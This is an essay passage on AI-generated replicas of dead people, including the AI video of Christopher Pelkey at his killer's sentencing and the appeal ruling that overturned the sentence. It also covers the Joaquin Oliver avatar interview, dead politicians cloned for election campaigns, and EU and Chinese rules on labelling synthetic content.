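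About 20 people came to the hearing on 1 May 2025, and ten of them spoke for Pelkey while a slideshow showed him with his family (Martinson, 2025, *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*). The AI video came last. The figure first introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. Wales had it tell Horcasitas that the two men might have become friends if they had met under different circumstances. It continued, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

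The judge heard Pelkey's story in several forms that day:

| What the judge heard | Who chose the words | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage of Pelkey, included in the video | Pelkey | Recording |
| A statement Pelkey had written, read by his brother | Pelkey | Quotation |
| Relatives and friends speaking about him | The speakers | Testimony, in the everyday sense |
| The AI figure of Pelkey | His sister | Attributed speech |

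### "Obvious forgiveness"

Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He said it felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas" fitted what he had heard that day about Pelkey's character. He said the family had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart, as you saw it", and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum.

Wales had her brother express a general belief in forgiveness, but she did not write "I forgive you" in the lines addressed to Horcasitas. Lang understandably took the general belief to mean that Pelkey forgave Horcasitas. The family's own lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, called the video a message of forgiveness, and Cassell (2025), in *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing*, wrote that Pelkey appeared to be asking for leniency. But the forgiveness Lang heard came from what Wales, while grieving,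 imagined her brother saying, and she did not share it.

Lang's remark about the maximum sentence is stranger. Wales's script did not mention sentencing, so he was treating her omission as her brother's restraint.

The words "as you saw it" suggest that Lang knew the family had supplied the speech, but he still called the forgiveness "his". That fits the experiments in which telling people that AI had made a video did little to change what they intended to do.

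The defence asked for seven years and the prosecutors for nine, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal judges' opinion at length. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* puts the prosecutors' request a year below the final sentence, which would make it 9.5 years. Lang imposed 10.5 years and remarked that this was more than the State had asked for. It was also the most he could impose, because the State had not alleged any aggravating factors.

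The forgiveness Lang admired therefore did not shorten the sentence. A merciful message could still have hurt Horcasitas by making Pelkey more likeable and his death seem a greater loss. But the family's anger and the dozens of letters might have led to the same sentence without the video.

### Why the appeals court ordered a new sentencing

Horcasitas's lawyer did not object at the hearing. Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, criticises Lang for allowing the video without giving the defence notice. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear who had known about the video in advance, and the prosecutors say they did not know what the family would present. The family's lawyers argued that Arizona law doesn't require victims to disclose their statements beforehand.

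Because nobody had objected at the time, the appeal judges looked only for "fundamental error", a mistake serious enough to make the proceedings unfair. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video did not disclose who had written the words, that no evidence showed they were Pelkey's views, and that her client had no real chance to rebut them. She said the video gave the words an authenticity they would have lacked if a relative had read them aloud.

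The State replied that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and it was consistent with the statement another brother read out. It also argued that Lang had not considered the video when he chose the sentence. According to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), from the legal publisher Mealey's, the State and the family also said the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings.

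These are fair arguments that Pelkey was a forgiving man, and CBS News reports that nearly 50 letters from family and friends echoed the video's message. But the arguments and letters are evidence about his character, and the video also presented particular sentences as his.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but cancelled the sentence and ordered resentencing. The three judges compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which were used in *State v. Rose* (2013). The Arizona Supreme Court had thought those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial. The photographs recorded a real event, whereas the video showed Pelkey's thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges thought it erased the "interpretive distance" between what a family believes somebody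 would have said and that person's own voice. They did not object to the real footage.

The video opened by disclosing that a computer had made the picture and sound, but the script then had the figure assure the court that it was "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been, unlike the portrayal of him in the courtroom. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges wrote. The disclaimer itself attributed words to Pelkey, since a clone of his voice delivered it.

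In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, Brown (2026) also interprets the ruling to mean that disclosing that the video was artificial did not solve the problem of attribution. The judges were not considering a video captioned "Stacey Wales wrote these words, and her brother never said them", but their reasoning would still apply to most first-person replicas of a victim, because these present a relative's ideas as the victim's own.

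The ruling is weakest on the video's effect. The judges admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video had influenced the sentence, but they had "no question it played a role". Lang's praise makes that plausible, though a judge can be moved by a video and still base the sentence on other things. The judges nevertheless concluded that the video had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair".

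### The family's reply

Wales doesn't deny that she wanted to influence the judge. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that nobody leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful, and that it is hard to convey a 37-year life in a two-hour hearing. Courts already allow emotional appeals at sentencing. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed states to admit victim impact statements even when a jury is deciding on the death penalty. According to Mind Matters (2025), many states now place few limits on the content of families' emotional appeals.

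This is a good answer to the complaint from Horcasitas's side that the video carried "undue emotional weight". It is a weaker answer to the judges, whose main objection was that the words were not Pelkey's. A sobbing sister can be more moving than an avatar, but everyone can see that she is speaking for herself.

American courts worried about speaking for the dead before AI made it easy. In *Drayden v. White* (2000), a federal appeals court criticised a prosecutor for delivering part of his closing argument in the voice of the murder victim, but let the conviction stand. His performance was closer to Cicero's than to Wales's because the jurors could see that he was the one speaking.

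Wales also stresses that the family made the video only after the guilty verdict, that no jury saw it, and that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned it once. However, Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who has studied AI in court cases, told Kim in May 2025 that the video's impact was limited because it was shown to a judge and not submitted as evidence. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought statements of this kind were probably the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos. But after seeing the video, an experienced judge spoke of the victim's forgiveness as a fact, which is a reason to doubt that legal training offers much protection.

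Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, wanted courts to allow AI statements generally, within reasonable limits. Wales makes a similar case by comparing AI video with photography, which she says took about 15 years and five landmark cases to gain acceptance in American courts. The comparison supports patience with a new technology, but a witness can confirm that a photograph accurately records what was in front of the camera, while nobody can confirm that Pelkey said these things.

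The family's best point is that it was unfair for Horcasitas to be able to address the judge when Pelkey could not. "Where are the rights for the victim?" Wales asked. The video did not really correct that imbalance, though, because Pelkey still had no say in it and it gave his sister a second statement.

Wales plans to read the script aloud at the new hearing, which had no firm date in October. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she told Gault. The judge would then hear the same words and might impose the same sentence, but he could see that Wales wrote them and consider that she herself wanted the maximum. However, Gault expects the same judge, Lang, to preside, and Lang cannot forget the video.

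Wales found making the video cathartic, and watching it let her teenage son hear his uncle say goodbye. The family could have had those benefits by watching it at home, where it would not have affected anyone's prison term.

### The interview with Joaquin Oliver

Wales chose every word of her brother's script, so she could at least explain it, but in a generated conversation there may be nobody who chose the words.

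Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 others at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, began campaigning for gun control. On 4 August 2025, which would have been Joaquin's 25th birthday, the former CNN journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with an AI avatar of Joaquin that Manuel and Patricia had created. Acosta asked the avatar what had happened to Joaquin and how to prevent gun violence. The software generated a reply about Joaquin losing his life too soon, followed by a call for stronger gun laws, mental health support and community engagement.

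Many viewers objected, and some asked why Acosta had not interviewed a living survivor. Manuel Oliver answered that he knew the avatar would not bring his son back and that people should be angrier about the shooting than about the AI.

He is entitled to that priority, but the interview didn't serve his cause well. A language model would probably produce a similar list of moderate policies for almost any young victim of gun violence, so viewers learned little about Joaquin. The format also misled them about the source of the answers. An interviewer asks questions because the other person might know something or say something unexpected, but a model has no memory of that day in Parkland. Manuel and Patricia Oliver could have answered in their own names, with far more authority.

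An earlier project by the family was more open about who was speaking. In 2024 they used a clone of Joaquin's voice in scripted phone calls to members of Congress, in which the voice explained that his parents had used AI to recreate it. The calls were still attributed speech, but listeners learned whose campaign it was.

### Dead politicians in election campaigns

Political parties have copied dead leaders whom nearly every voter knew to be dead, so these cases separate attributed speech from deception.

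M. Karunanidhi led the DMK, a party in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, for almost 50 years and died in 2018. In January 2024, a few months before a national election, an AI version of him appeared at a colleague's book launch and praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, the state's chief minister since 2021. The next month the rival AIADMK released a message in the cloned voice of its late leader, Jayalalithaa, asking supporters to back Edappadi Palaniswami. The party had fought over who would succeed her since her death in 2016, and Palaniswami led the winning faction.

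Before Indonesia's February 2024 elections, Erwin Aksa, a senior figure in the Golkar party, posted a video in which the former dictator Suharto appeared to urge people to vote for the party's candidates. Suharto, who had ruled through Golkar, died in 2008. Aksa told viewers that the video was made with AI. It drew millions of views on X, but that doesn't show that it changed any votes.

Supporters can say that this is ordinary politics, since parties have long put dead leaders on posters, played their old speeches and claimed to be carrying on their work. Karunanidhi's son had authority over his father's image and was the person best placed to object. But relying on him is a problem, because he was also the politician whom the replica praised.

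Unlike a poster of Karunanidhi, a replica can express new opinions in his name. If Stalin says his father would be proud of this government, his opponents can dispute the claim, and voters will discount it because it comes from him. When the replica delivers the praise, opponents who want to dispute it have to contradict what an admired dead man appears to say. Attributing a view to Jayalalithaa was more troubling still, because it gave her a position in a quarrel that began with her death.

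### What a label can repair

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI to make a "deep fake" to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty is lighter for art, satire and fiction, where the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work, and it doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. A political party that posted a video like the one of Suharto in Europe would have to label it, while a sister who made a video for a hearing probably would not.

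The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing persons", places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A court would probably apply this definition to dead people, though somebody could argue that they are no longer "existing", because viewers can mistake a fake of a dead person for an old recording as easily as they can mistake a fake of a living person for a real one.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate synthetic content must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms check for the hidden label and mark posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. These checks address a common problem with labels, which disappear when somebody crops or reposts a clip.

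Such labels can correct the false belief that a clip is a real recording of the person. They would protect a viewer who didn't know Suharto was dead, and a historian who found the clip in 50 years. But neither set of rules requires a label to identify who wrote the words. The Pelkey video opened with the kind of disclosure these labels are meant to provide, and the judge still heard the forgiveness in it as Pelkey's.

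A more useful label would state who chose the words and what they based them on. With the label "Written by his sister, from her memory of his beliefs", Lang would have known whose judgement he was weighing. For the Oliver interview, the label would have to be something like "generated by a language model and not checked by anyone before broadcast", if that was how the interview worked. Campaigners have a reason to avoid labels like these because they would weaken the effect, which is also a reason for regulators to require them.

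### A real letter and a later event

If the AI figure of Pelkey had read out the statement he had really written instead of the script, the words would have been a quotation that the court could have checked against the original. The delivery would still have been invented, and a laugh or a pause can change what a sentence means. Pelkey would also have written the words years earlier, without addressing his killer, and whoever made the video would have chosen which lines to include.

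A label could fix most of that by giving the letter's date, naming the person it was written for, and explaining that a computer supplied the voice. The appeal judges did not decide such a case. In a museum or a documentary, a labelled reading seems harmless if the person or the family agreed to it. At a sentencing, it would add only emotional force to what Pelkey's brother had already done by reading the statement himself.

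When a replica gives an opinion about something that happened after the person's death, there can be no original statement to check it against. Evidence about the person may still make the opinion likely. Karunanidhi probably would have supported his son Stalin in 2024, since Stalin had become the party's working president in 2017, while Karunanidhi still led it. But Karunanidhi never saw how his son governed, and people do change their minds about their successors. The Pelkey script's comment on his portrayal in court had the same problem, since both trials took place after he died.

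Labeling a replica's guess about what a dead person would think does not make it that person's opinion. Such a guess can still be worth hearing from someone who knew them well. M. K. Stalin could have told the audience on stage why he thought his father would approve of his government, and his rivals could have answered him.
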